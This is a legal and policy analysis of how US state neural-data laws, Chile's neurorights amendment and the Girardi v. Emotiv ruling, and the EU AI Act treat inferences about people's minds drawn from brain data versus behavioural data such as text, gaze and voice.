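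The claim about sensitivity is weaker, and the note offers no evidence for it. If sensitivity depends on what a company can learn today, ordinary writing that reveals a person's politics may be more sensitive than most headset recordings.

### Clauses that do reach behaviour

California law already counts some inferences as personal information, whatever their source. The committee's summary of existing law lists inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Californians can ask to see, correct or delete such a profile and can stop its sale, but the business does not need their consent to create it.

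California also treats some behavioural data as sensitive, including information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs and information that a business analyses concerning health. The contents of emails and text messages are sensitive too, unless the business is the intended recipient. A message to a friend is therefore sensitive if a data company obtains it, but a message to a chatbot probably is not, because the company running the chatbot is the recipient.

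Connecticut's most useful clause for regulating inference from behaviour defines "consumer health data" as any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. The law treats all such data as sensitive, so an app needs a user's consent to label her as depressed based on her private messages, even if nobody has measured her brain. The 2025 act added the word "status", which might cover "emotionally unstable" but hardly "angry" or "likely Republican". The act also gave people the right to access inferences that companies have drawn about them. A company that uses only public posts may be exempt, because Connecticut's definition of personal data excludes information that people have made public themselves.

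Spivack and Victory report that Colorado's regulations require consent for "sensitive data inferences", with some exceptions for people over 13. These are inferences about matters such as a person's religion or mental health, so they too can come from ordinary data. The category does not cover emotion or personality in general.

In Connecticut and Colorado, these clauses would do little for the job applicant with the emotional instability score. Connecticut exempts data that a company collects and uses in the course of someone's job application, and Colorado's privacy law does not treat job applicants as consumers. Both exemptions apply to the headset data as well as to the old posts. California's law covers applicants, so there she could limit some uses of the headset data and ask to see and correct a profile based on her writing.

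### Bills in 2026

In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in six states introduced nine bills on neural data, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) reports that some proposals expressly counted information derived from behaviour as neural data, while others excluded it.

Illinois SB 2994 would have fixed the mistake in Montana's law by covering any organisation that sells neurotechnology to consumers or handles neurotechnology data. Its definition is nearly the same as Montana's and also excludes nonneural information. The bill would also have barred employers, with some exceptions, from requesting neurotechnology data or relying on it in hiring. This would have helped a job applicant whose data came from a headset, but not one judged on old posts.

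Illinois HB 5179 covers information that "concerns" nervous system activity, wording that Colorado abandoned. The information must also be something a "neural device" can monitor, record, analyse or manipulate, and the bill defines such a device as one that can modify how the central nervous system responds. A headset that only records might not qualify, so the bill could fail to cover the simplest form of mind reading.

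Virginia's HB 654 would classify neural data as biometric data. Virginia's existing law treats biometric data as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify a particular person, so the bill might protect neural data only when they are used for identification, as Colorado's law does. Vermont's H.814 focuses on brain-computer interfaces in health settings. It would require specific written consent before anyone uses an interface to bypass a person's conscious decision-making. This would protect people against manipulation by a device but would not cover inference from behaviour.

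In February 2026, Cooley described HB 5179 as newly introduced. Morrison Foerster still listed the Virginia bill and Illinois SB 2994 as proposals in March, and Vermont's bill was before a state Senate committee in April. Whether any of the four later passed is unconfirmed, so they are better evidence of what legislators wanted the law to cover than of what it covered in December 2026. A California bill on data from brain-computer interfaces, SB 44, failed on 2 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

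Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. The study would also cover "other related data", such as heart rate, eye movements, voice and facial expressions, where they can reveal a mental state. The bill thus treats behavioural data as part of the same problem without calling them neural, but it would not itself require companies to get consent.

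In November 2026, federal protection still came from general law. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case.

California's workplace law, AB 1883, can reach inference from behaviour. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the version that passed as restricting tools that recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or that collect neural data to monitor workers. The law defines neural data narrowly, but its restriction on inferring emotion does not depend on that definition. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, surveillance tools under the law include those that collect employees'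 communications and behaviour, so the restriction can apply to emotion inferred from email as well as from a headset.

The legislature narrowed the bill through amendments. The 18 May version, summarised in the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), also barred employers from drawing inferences from a worker's gait or about legally protected activity, such as union organising. Later amendments removed workers' right to sue. The trade publication HR Dive reports that employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, and that each violation carries a $500 penalty.

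The restriction would apply to an employer that used AI to track an employee's frustration through her emails, unless an exception such as safety applied. It is less clear whether it would protect the applicant, who is not yet an employee. Barnes & Thornburg quote a definition of neural data that refers to an "employee's" nervous system, where the original bill referred to a "worker's". The screening service could also argue that the law restricts only inferences about an emotional state, and that emotional instability is a lasting disposition.

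## What did Chile's constitutional protection achieve in court?

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain data, three years before the first American states passed neural data laws. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered a headset company to delete one man's brain data and told two government agencies to examine the device. The health agency then concluded that the headset fell outside its ordinary powers. In April 2026 a bill with detailed rules for such products was still before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies.

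### The 2021 amendment

The amendment, Law 21.383, added a paragraph to the part of the constitution that already protected life and physical and mental integrity. The paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their integrity. It also requires legislation to regulate how such technology is used on people, and especially to safeguard "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

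Five senators, including Guido Girardi, proposed the amendment on 7 October 2020, according to the official legislative history, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024). *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) reports that the senators wanted five new rights based on the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste's proposals: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement and protection from algorithmic bias. Legislators found words such as "mind" and "thoughts" too hard to define and settled for a much less ambitious general principle. Nobody in either chamber voted against the amendment.

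The constitutional paragraph does not define brain activity, so it avoids the disputes over anatomy and devices that complicate the American statutes. But it leaves judges to decide what it covers and whether anyone can rely on it before Chile's Congress passes detailed rules. Belisario and colleagues read it as an instruction to the legislature that created no new right, but the Supreme Court called it "a direct mandate of protection" and applied it without waiting for a statute.

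### Girardi's headset

Girardi, by then a former senator, bought an Insight from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The Insight is a wireless headband that records the brain's electrical activity. The judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) gives his account of what happened next. The headset arrived on 21 March 2022. He opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and installed its software, accepting the terms at both steps. He chose the free licence over the paid "PRO" version, so he could not export his recordings, but Emotiv stored all of them in its cloud.

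Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino report in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that users who accepted the free licence's terms also gave Emotiv a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over the recorded data. They suggest that calling this arrangement "free" could be a misleading commercial practice under EU consumer law, since the customer provides data in exchange.

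Girardi brought an action for protection, a procedure that lets a person ask a court directly to stop a violation of constitutional rights. His complaint listed risks, including that hackers might steal his brain data, that somebody might re-identify him from it, and that Emotiv might sell it or reuse it without his consent. He did not allege that anyone had already misused it. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account. He asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

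Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and that the risks to him were hypothetical and common to any online service. It said that users could withdraw their consent at any time, but that he had never asked to and had not answered its emails on the subject. Chile's 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, does not cover data that nobody can link to an identifiable person, which it treats as statistics. Emotiv said that its research data were fully anonymised and therefore fell outside the law.

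Girardi lost in the Santiago Court of Appeals in May 2023. On 9 August the Supreme Court reversed that decision, in case 105.065-2023.

### The court's reasons

The Supreme Court of Chile held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy, both of which were in the constitution before the 2021 amendment. The judges quoted the amendment and the senators' reasons for proposing it, along with international declarations on science and human rights. They concluded that the state must take special care with technologies that expose aspects of a person which nobody could have known a few years earlier. They did not decide whether brain recordings are personal or sensitive data under Chilean law. The word "neurorights" does not appear in the judgment, although commentators know the case as the first neurorights judgment in the world.

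The judges answered the anonymisation defence with an ordinary statute, Law 20.120, which requires prior, express, free and informed consent for scientific research on human beings. The participant, the head of the research and the director of the institution must all sign a record of that consent, and researchers must ask again if the conditions change significantly. Emotiv argued that anonymised recordings were mere statistics, but the court held that it first needed Girardi's consent to use them for research. His acceptance of the terms as a customer did not count as tacit consent, because he had to agree specifically, knowing the purpose of the research.

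This is the most persuasive part of the judgment. Anonymising a recording removes the name but doesn't show that the person agreed to take part in a study. The argument also doesn't depend on the data coming from a brain, so it could apply to a company that kept its customers' conversations for research on human behaviour. Belisario and colleagues object that Law 20.120 is stricter than data protection law and comes with a system of ethical review, and that the court never explained how a company like Emotiv should fit into that system.

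The remaining ground was that Emotiv had sold the Insight without official review. The court considered it "absolutely" necessary for the relevant authority to analyse a device like this before anyone sells or uses it in Chile. It found that Emotiv had not obtained all the relevant authorisations and that the health authority had not studied the product.

There was little evidence for that finding. Chile's public health institute, the Instituto de Salud Pública, had told the appeal court that the Insight needed neither authorisation nor registration, and the Ministry of Health had agreed. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues at one point say the health authority confirmed that approvals were missing, but the judgment records the opposite. Only the customs service identified a missing document, a customs destination certificate. The court therefore had one specific breach of import rules to rely on,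 and it drew a much broader duty of prior review from constitutional principle. The text of the judgment supports Belisario and colleagues' complaint that the court gave no legal basis for the institute's new role.

### What the court ordered

As Girardi had asked, the court ordered Emotiv to erase, without further procedure, all the information in its cloud or portals that related to his use of the Insight headset. It also told the health institute and the customs authority to evaluate the headset so that its sale, use and data handling would comply with the law. The court neither required Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy nor banned sales during the evaluation. Whether Emotiv voluntarily stopped selling the headset in Chile is unconfirmed.

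The deletion order covered only Girardi's data, so it did not directly help other Chileans who had used an Insight, although they could cite the judgment in their own cases. The judges also did not address a conflict between the order and Emotiv's defence that it had anonymised the research data. Emotiv could delete Girardi's recordings only if it could still identify them, in which case they had not been truly anonymised.

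Girardi won without having to show that the product had caused him a loss, which Kaminski says is difficult in lawsuits over AI. The Chilean court accepted that storing the data and selling an unexamined device could violate a person's rights before any further harm occurred.

The court then ordered officials to inspect the product, which is the main tool of risk regulation. Girardi had claimed a right over information from his own brain, and the inspection he obtained could also protect every later buyer. The order therefore makes sense as a response to the limits of a single lawsuit, but it works only if some agency has the power to carry out the inspection and act on the result.

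### The search for a regulator

The health institute reported in March 2024 and issued a formal resolution on 31 May. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes the institute's reasoning. Under Chile's rules, a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device, so recording brain activity did not by itself make the Insight one. Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device and was outside its ordinary jurisdiction.

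The institute had told the appeal court essentially the same thing before Girardi won. The Supreme Court had asked for a full study in light of the new constitutional paragraph, but it could not give the institute new standards to apply. A company that does not present its headset as medical can therefore sell it without medical-device review, even if the headset scores its wearer's mental state.

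Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues argue that EU law would be stricter, because its medical device rules also cover some listed products with no medical purpose. However, the brain equipment on that list stimulates the brain, and the Insight only records brain activity. A European buyer would probably face the same gap in medical device law.

A bill in Chile's Congress, Bulletin 13.828-19, could fill the gap. It would implement the constitutional paragraph with detailed rules on neurotechnology, including informed consent for recreational devices, and would classify neural data as sensitive. The Senate has passed it. In an article accepted for publication in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues thought the bill unlikely to be revived, but in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was again hearing presentations on it and had scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste. No later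 step is confirmed, so the bill should not be counted as law.

Doctors and lawyers have criticised the bill because it could harm patients. According to Belisario and colleagues, it would prohibit brain-computer interfaces for people who cannot consent, including some who have no other way to communicate. It defines neurotechnology so broadly that it might also cover deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and the monitoring of brain activity during surgery. A strict consent rule suits recreational headsets much better than the treatment of unconscious stroke patients, but the bill defines its subject by contact with the nervous system, which makes the two hard to separate.

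Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, may provide a more suitable regulator. Belisario and colleagues describe the bill behind it as an attempt to bring Chilean law into line with European standards and create a data protection agency. The agency could investigate how a company handles brain data without first deciding whether its headset is a medical device. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in late October senators backed a delay until 15 October 2027, and the five seats on the agency's board were empty (Rijo, 2026, *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027*). It is unconfirmed whether the delay passed in time.

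### Would ordinary privacy law have been enough?

Belisario and colleagues think the court should have decided the whole case under data protection law. The constitution already had a separate clause on privacy and personal data, and Law 19.628 already gave people a right to have their data deleted. They argue that a new technological threat to an existing right does not create a new right, just as the invention of a weapon does not change the right to life. They also describe the lawsuit as theatre, staged by Girardi, an experienced politician, to lend legitimacy to the pending bill. They may be right about his motives, but those do not affect whether Emotiv needed his consent.

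Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues defend neurorights because they see gaps in data protection law. It applies only to data about identifiable people, so a company can escape it by anonymising. An anonymised recording might become identifiable later, and might reveal more about the person as decoding improves. They add that the law focuses on isolated pieces of data and neglects what companies infer from them. They consider consent a false safeguard, since a customer who has already bought a headset must accept the terms to use it properly. Amunátegui Perelló (2025), in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, likewise holds that the technology makes neurorights necessary.

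Most of these weaknesses affect search histories and private messages as much as brain recordings. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues also concede that the court could have interpreted the existing law to treat neural data as sensitive.

On the facts of this case, the critics have the better argument. Emotiv said that Girardi could have withdrawn his consent and requested deletion, so he probably did not need a constitutional amendment to have his account data erased. For the research data, the court relied on a statute that predated the amendment by 15 years. The demand for prior review was the part of the ruling that depended most on the amendment, and it led an agency to repeat that it had no jurisdiction. Stanford Law School's article defends the amendment more modestly, arguing that it gives information derived from brain activity a constitutional status that ordinary privacy rules do not.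 That status could matter in a future case that those rules do not cover, but it is not clear that Girardi's was such a case.

### Could the clause cover text or faces?

Taken literally, "information coming from" brain activity could include everything a person says or does. California's legislators excluded nonneural information to avoid that result, but Chile's wording has no such exclusion. A Chilean court would probably still read it more narrowly. The Supreme Court stressed that the brain's electrical activity used to be absolutely private and dealt with only in medical settings, which isn't true of a face or an old post.

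The clause could have the odd result that a person's protection depends on which device detects her facial expression. Emotiv advertises software that uses its Insight headset to detect facial expressions and produce "performance metrics". A wearer could argue that those outputs come from her brain activity, although the Supreme Court did not say how the law should treat such scores. She would have a much weaker claim under the clause if a webcam detected the same expression.

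Lawyers could instead cite the first half of the paragraph, which requires technological development to respect mental integrity and does not mention the brain. The court also wrote of protecting human integrity "in its totality", including privacy. A judge might use that language against a camera that scores employees' emotions, but the ruling would rest mainly on rights to integrity and privacy that Chileans had before the amendment.

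The 1999 data protection law looks more useful to the job applicant whom a screening service scores as emotionally unstable from her old posts. According to Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, sensitive data under that law include information about a person's moral characteristics, political opinions, religious beliefs and mental health. A company needs legal authority or the person's consent to process them. Because the law defines these data by what they are about, it could cover her score whether it came from a headset or from her writing. Until the new agency starts work, though, she would probably have to go to court herself, as Girardi did.

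## Should brain data be treated differently from behaviour?

Chile's amendment and the American neural data laws rest on the assumption that information from the brain deserves protection that a diary or a voice recording does not. Critics call this neural exceptionalism. Its supporters argue that people cannot easily control their neural signals, that these signals can reveal thoughts nobody has expressed, and that they are closely tied to the body. They also argue that neural data can guide devices that act back on the brain, and that regulators can distinguish a headset from other products. Some of these arguments justify extra duties for devices, but none justifies leaving inference from behaviour unregulated.

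### Control over the signal

Ienca writes that a right to mental privacy would also cover brain data that people control only partly or not at all, because they choose what they say but not what a headset records. López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor (2024) describe a workplace risk in *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*. People who resent a colleague usually hide it by behaving politely, but an employer who assessed them from neural data could discipline them for hostility they had never shown.

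Text differs from brain data because writers choose their words, but they don't choose what a model infers from them. Even clicks can reveal more than people intend. López-Silva and colleagues cite research by Michal Kosinski and others that used Facebook likes to predict sexual orientation, intelligence and substance abuse. Gaze and voice are more like brain signals, since few people can fully control where their eyes jump or whether their voice shakes.

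However, brain data look safer than behaviour when we consider people's control over the recording rather than over the signal itself. *Representation Learning and Pattern Recognition in Cognitive Biometrics*, a survey of systems that recognise people by signals from the brain, heart and nervous system, describes covert or remote capture of these signals as unlikely with current sensors. By contrast, a camera can follow a shopper's gaze without her knowledge, and anyone can copy a public post. Brain data lose this advantage if an employer requires workers to wear a headset, or if a company sells one for games and then uses it to score the wearer's moods.

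### Thoughts nobody has expressed

Brain data differs from behaviour in that it can be collected from someone who says and writes nothing, such as a job applicant sitting silently in a headset. López-Silva and colleagues cite brain-scanner studies in which decoders identified which picture, from a large set of new images, a person had seen. They fear that investigators could use such access to make suspects incriminate themselves, that people could lose control over which of their own memories they confront, and that nobody would feel free to fantasise. Some uses could be lawful, because European human rights law does not forbid all brain-reading without consent in criminal justice, according to *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*.

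Supporters of special protection for brain data often go further. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that if thought is inviolable, the data "that can be used to infer it" should be too. But that reasoning would also protect search histories and private messages, which can also be used to infer thoughts. Gaze can reveal unexpressed thoughts too, such as when someone keeps looking at a colleague she has never mentioned.

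López-Silva and colleagues also suggest that neural data give more direct access to the mind, because they need not pass through behaviour. In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, the neuroscientists Cohen and Halassa (2026) dispute how much this matters. They explain that attention is a hidden state, which researchers estimate from things they can measure, such as how fast someone clicks when a picture appears. Alpha waves, a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second that many consumer headsets use, are another such measurement, and they correlate with attention in some people under some conditions. Cohen and Halassa think that everyday wearables can often infer mental states better from bodily signals than from brain signals recorded at the scalp.

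"Direct" therefore describes the route a signal takes, and a direct route does not make the resulting inference more accurate. The remaining argument is again about control, because a person has fewer chances to hide something when the signal bypasses her behaviour.

### Ties to the body

López-Silva and colleagues argue that some neural activity exists to represent the world, so the information it carries is part of the brain itself. In their view, this information partly makes up a person, unlike a bank record, which only describes its owner.

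The first version of Chile's neurotechnology bill applied the rules on organ transplantation and donation to neural data. Legislators later dropped the provision. A Brazilian bill, 1229/21, took a similar approach and would have forbidden companies to share neural data for profit.

López-Silva and colleagues accept that neural data may be unusually close to the self, but reject the comparison with organs. Taking a kidney removes tissue from the donor, whereas EEG electrodes only copy a signal. A microphone likewise copies a sound made by someone's body, and few people would regulate the recording as tissue. Brain implants do raise questions of bodily integrity, but those come from the surgery and would arise even if the implant stored no data.

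### Devices that act back on the brain

*Minding rights*, an article on the legal and ethical foundations of neurorights, explains that neurotechnology can be used to access mental states, check or override what people say about those states, and control them, including through direct brain stimulation. A device could detect a low mood and immediately stimulate the brain to change it, possibly before the wearer had a chance to notice or refuse.

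Behavioural data can also help systems influence people. A chatbot can adjust its next sentence to a user's mood, and a virtual reality headset can change a scene according to where the wearer looks. These systems work through the senses, so the user has some opportunity to disagree or look away, though she may not take it. It is less certain whether neural data would make ordinary persuasion more effective. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* presents this as a possibility, by comparison with advertising, education and economic incentives.

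Brain stimulation is the clearest case for stricter rules, but the argument there concerns what a device does to the brain rather than the data it collects. It does not apply to the headset in the Chilean lawsuit, which only recorded brain activity.

### A boundary that regulators can use

Officials can find out who sells headsets and implants, but almost every business handles behavioural data. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* (2024) argues that legislatures should write rules specifically for neural information, as they have for genetic information.

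López-Silva and colleagues argue that neural data predict behaviour better than genetic data do, because the brain reflects a person's experience as well as her genes. That may justify protecting neural data at least as strictly as genetic data, but it gives no reason to protect them more strictly than records of the behaviour itself.

The boundary is also clear for an EEG headset but not for a muscle-sensing wristband, as the American definitions show. A better practical argument for treating brain data differently is that it is easier to regulate a technology early. López-Silva and colleagues cite David Collingridge's observation that nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, by which time it is hard to change. Their example is Facebook, where governments and users began to take privacy seriously only after the damage had begun. This is a good reason to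 regulate headsets early, but because Facebook collects behavioural data, it is a poor reason to exempt such data.

### The substitution problem

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove makes the main objection to a separate category for neural data. He accepts that the law needs to protect neural data but considers this far from sufficient. He thinks definitions limited to the central nervous system are too narrow, and that even a broader definition would fail to protect the mind because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data.

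Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, explains how inference undermines consent. His best-known example is the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The customers knew they were revealing what they bought, but not that it revealed a pregnancy. Similarly, a company that needs consent to infer someone's mood from a headset may be able to infer it from her messages instead.

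A company can substitute behavioural data for brain data only when both support the same claim. Old posts cannot replace a brain scan for working out what picture a silent person is imagining, but they can replace a headset for producing a personality score, which is the sort of claim an employer would pay for.

Solove's argument also weakens the case for simply adding items to the list of sensitive data. If vitamin purchases can reveal a pregnancy, almost any data might reveal something about a mind, and he concludes that deciding which data are sensitive becomes nearly impossible. This favours rules about claims or uses over a longer list of data sources.

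In the ethics paper *Brain Data in Context*, Susser and Cabrera (2023) conclude that brain data do not yet raise privacy concerns different in kind from those of gene sequencing or online surveillance. They warn that stressing what is special about the brain could weaken efforts to improve privacy law in general. They prefer to ask whether information is moving in a way that fits the setting in which a person gave it. For example, a patient expects her neurologist, but not an advertiser, to see her EEG. The same test applies to what she writes to her doctor.

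In a Scientific American essay, *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy*, Cabrera adds that observers need behaviour and social context to interpret brain activity. A company is therefore likely to combine headset data with other sources, and a law that covers only one source may not cover the result. Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Nita Farahany have the same worry about the Chilean and American laws, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*. The laws protect the raw recordings, but companies could still sell inferences they make by combining those recordings with other digital data.

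López-Silva and colleagues reply that governments can work on both problems at once, just as they can improve access to health care while regulating construction on dangerous sites. This is true in principle, but the two efforts have not been independent in practice, because the Neurorights Foundation has advised American states to leave nonneural inferences out of their bills.

Some people who helped to establish legal protection for neural data now want it to depend on how the data is used. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Chilean case, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) that rules based on use would protect people without holding back basic brain research. A World Economic Forum article (2025) calls on regulators to protect people from inferences about their mental and health states, whatever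 the data source.

### Cognitive biometrics

Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, propose a category between neural data and all behaviour. They use the term "cognitive biometrics" for the processing of data about mental states by wearables and other consumer devices, including data about what people think, feel and are motivated to do. UNESCO's 2024 draft recommendation on neurotechnology made a related distinction. According to *Cognitive frontiers*, the draft treated neural data together with cognitive biometric data, which covered other inferences about mental states from devices and biosensors.

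This category would cover several of the hard cases, such as stress that a watch estimates from heart rate or interest that a virtual reality headset estimates from gaze, without any argument about which nerves the device measured. Voice is less certain, because a microphone is a sensor but not obviously a biosensor. Typed text would probably remain outside, so the applicant whose score came from her old posts would not be helped. The change would, however, make it harder for a company to switch from one wearable to another.

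The term "cognitive biometrics" could also cause problems, because the survey mentioned earlier used it to mean recognising who somebody is. Virginia's law treats biometric data as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone. If a legislature added cognitive biometrics to a law like that, companies could still infer moods without the extra safeguards for sensitive data.

### Can a brain recording settle what someone thinks?

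Some philosophers doubt that a brain recording could ever show what a person believes. They are externalists, who hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the thinker's head. Rainey's *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* applies this view to neurorights, using an example from Tyler Burge.

Even a perfect brain scan may not be enough to tell two beliefs apart. For example, Donald has gout and believes that he does not have arthritis. He is wrong, because gout is a form of arthritis. A physically identical Donald would be right if he lived in a community that used "arthritis" for every inflammation of the joints except gout. The two men's brains are the same, but the content of their beliefs differs because the word means something different in each community.

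Rainey concludes that decoders predict mental states rather than read them. He therefore sees the harm as misrepresentation, in which an institution reduces a person to a stream of data and ignores her own perspective. He thinks regulating brain data and its applications can address this without new neurorights.

One reply is that decoders do not have to rely on brain data alone. Researchers also train them on what participants saw or heard, and a company usually knows what language its customers speak. Another is that Burge's example concerns beliefs, while whether someone is anxious probably depends much less on how her community uses a word. A third is that an employer can reject an applicant because of a prediction, whether or not it counts as mind reading.

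The objection therefore does more to correct exaggerated claims than to show that people have nothing to fear. It also weakens neural exceptionalism, the view that brain data needs special treatment, because text carries some of the social context that a brain signal lacks and so may be better evidence of what someone believes. Rainey's remedy is narrower than the harm he describes, since misrepresenting someone based on her posts disregards her perspective just as much as misrepresenting her based on her brain data.

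### The trouble with "mental data"

*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* uses "mental data" only for neural data that someone has interpreted to infer a mental process, such as an underlying intention. If the law should cover more than neural data, "mental data" may therefore be a confusing name for the wider category.

Horiuchi avoids the term "mental data" because it makes a guess sound like an observation. In a forensic hospital, staff might record a patient's supposed intention as a finding and treat his denial as less reliable. The problem would be worse if the category also included weak inferences from faces and posts. A company could then tell customers that it holds their "mental data" when it has only a poor prediction.

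But a law can protect people from a claim without treating it as true, as defamation law does with falsehoods. Legislators could also require companies to describe their outputs as predictions. The objection is a good reason to avoid the label, but not a reason for the law to cover fewer inferences. The label "neural data" has a milder version of the same problem, since an unreliable estimate of attention may seem more scientific when it is based on brain data.

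### Extra duties without a new right

López-Silva and colleagues believe that neural data create distinctive risks, but they do not think this settles whether people need a new right. It might be enough for legislatures to treat neural data as a special kind of sensitive data and strengthen the safeguards for it in existing law. This conclusion is sensible because the premises that withstand criticism support fairly specific duties.

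Because people cannot control what a headset picks up, employers should not be able to make them wear one, and companies should need separate consent for each kind of inference. Brain data could reveal unexpressed thoughts, and better decoders could later extract more from raw recordings, which is a reason to limit how long companies keep them. The argument from the body adds little for headsets, but devices that stimulate the brain need safety testing and a way for the wearer to stop them.

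The strongest argument for exempting behaviour is that the law needs a workable boundary, but this only counts against regulating all collection of behavioural data. A company that sells scores for emotional instability knows it is selling them, and a regulator can apply a rule to the scores without supervising every click. To justify exempting those scores, supporters of a separate neural category would have to show that a claim about someone's mind does less harm when it comes from her writing than from her brain data. Their premises concern only how companies obtain brain data and what devices can do with that data.

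## What do risk-tiered AI laws forbid, restrict and leave alone?

The European Union's AI Act regulates inference about minds mainly according to who makes the inference and why. It bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data, and it bans anyone from using AI to deduce a person's politics or religion from such data. The Act allows most other emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and sets conditions on its use. Few of these rules apply to inference from text, although software that scores job applicants is high-risk whatever data it uses.

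The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires companies to tell people about certain other systems, and leaves the rest alone. Its duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. The Commission has published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means.

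### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to the employers and schools that use them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) define workplaces and education broadly. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. A recruiter therefore cannot use software that infers an applicant's emotions from her face during a video interview. Education includes online courses, vocational schools and admissions tests.

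Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. They doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought workers and students were in too weak a position to refuse it. The second reason would justify the ban even if the technology became accurate.

A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same software on its customers. The Commission also lets an employer use emotion recognition to train an employee, provided that the results never reach human resources and cannot affect her job. This exception is sensible, but it does not appear in Article 5(1)(f), so an employer who relied on it would be taking a legal risk.

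The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Under the medical exception, therapy means using medical devices that carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A system that helps an autistic employee understand her colleagues' emotions could qualify, but one that monitors staff for stress, burnout or depression could not. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the safety exception to catch thieves. An employer could monitor the anxiety or boredom of people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but could not use the data to judge their performance.

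### Emotions and physical states

Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, does not count "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" as emotions or intentions. A company can therefore monitor a pilot or lorry driver for tiredness without breaching the ban. The recital also excludes the detection of obvious expressions, so software that counts how often a newsreader smiles is not recognising emotions unless it infers from the smiles that she is happy.

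The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use two examples to show what counts as emotion recognition. A system that tracks a video game player's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze to detect excitement or frustration counts, but one that tracks the same four things in a driver to detect drowsiness does not. The measurements are alike, so the classification depends on what each system infers about the person.

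Classifying a system by what it claims to detect is difficult when the claim is ambiguous. The Commission treats a driver who "loses focus" as being in a physical state, yet its 2025 guidelines treat software that infers students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, which schools may not use. The 2025 guidelines also state that detecting whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but they class a workplace system that detects depression as banned. Depression is an illness, so a vendor could cite the first statement to dispute the ban. The Commission is probably right to class the system as banned, because a system usually detects depression through signs of low mood, but neither set of guidelines explains how to treat an illness that consists partly of emotions.

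Vendors might also rename their outputs. The Commission would still treat a finding that someone shows an "angry attitude" as a finding about emotion, but it does not address labels such as "alertness" or "mental load", which could describe either tiredness or frustration.

### Biometric data, and why words fall outside it

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts data from faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats, typing rhythm and EEG as biometric.

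The AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader than any of the American definitions of neural data. It covers data from an EEG headset or a heart-rate watch, and very probably from a muscle-sensing wristband. The GDPR limits biometric data to data that allow or confirm unique identification, but the AI Act left that condition out. A company therefore cannot argue, as it could under Colorado's wording, that it reads a customer's moods without using the data to identify her.

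The definition covers the way an employee types an email but not the meaning of her words, so an employer who infers anger only from what she wrote is not using biometric data.

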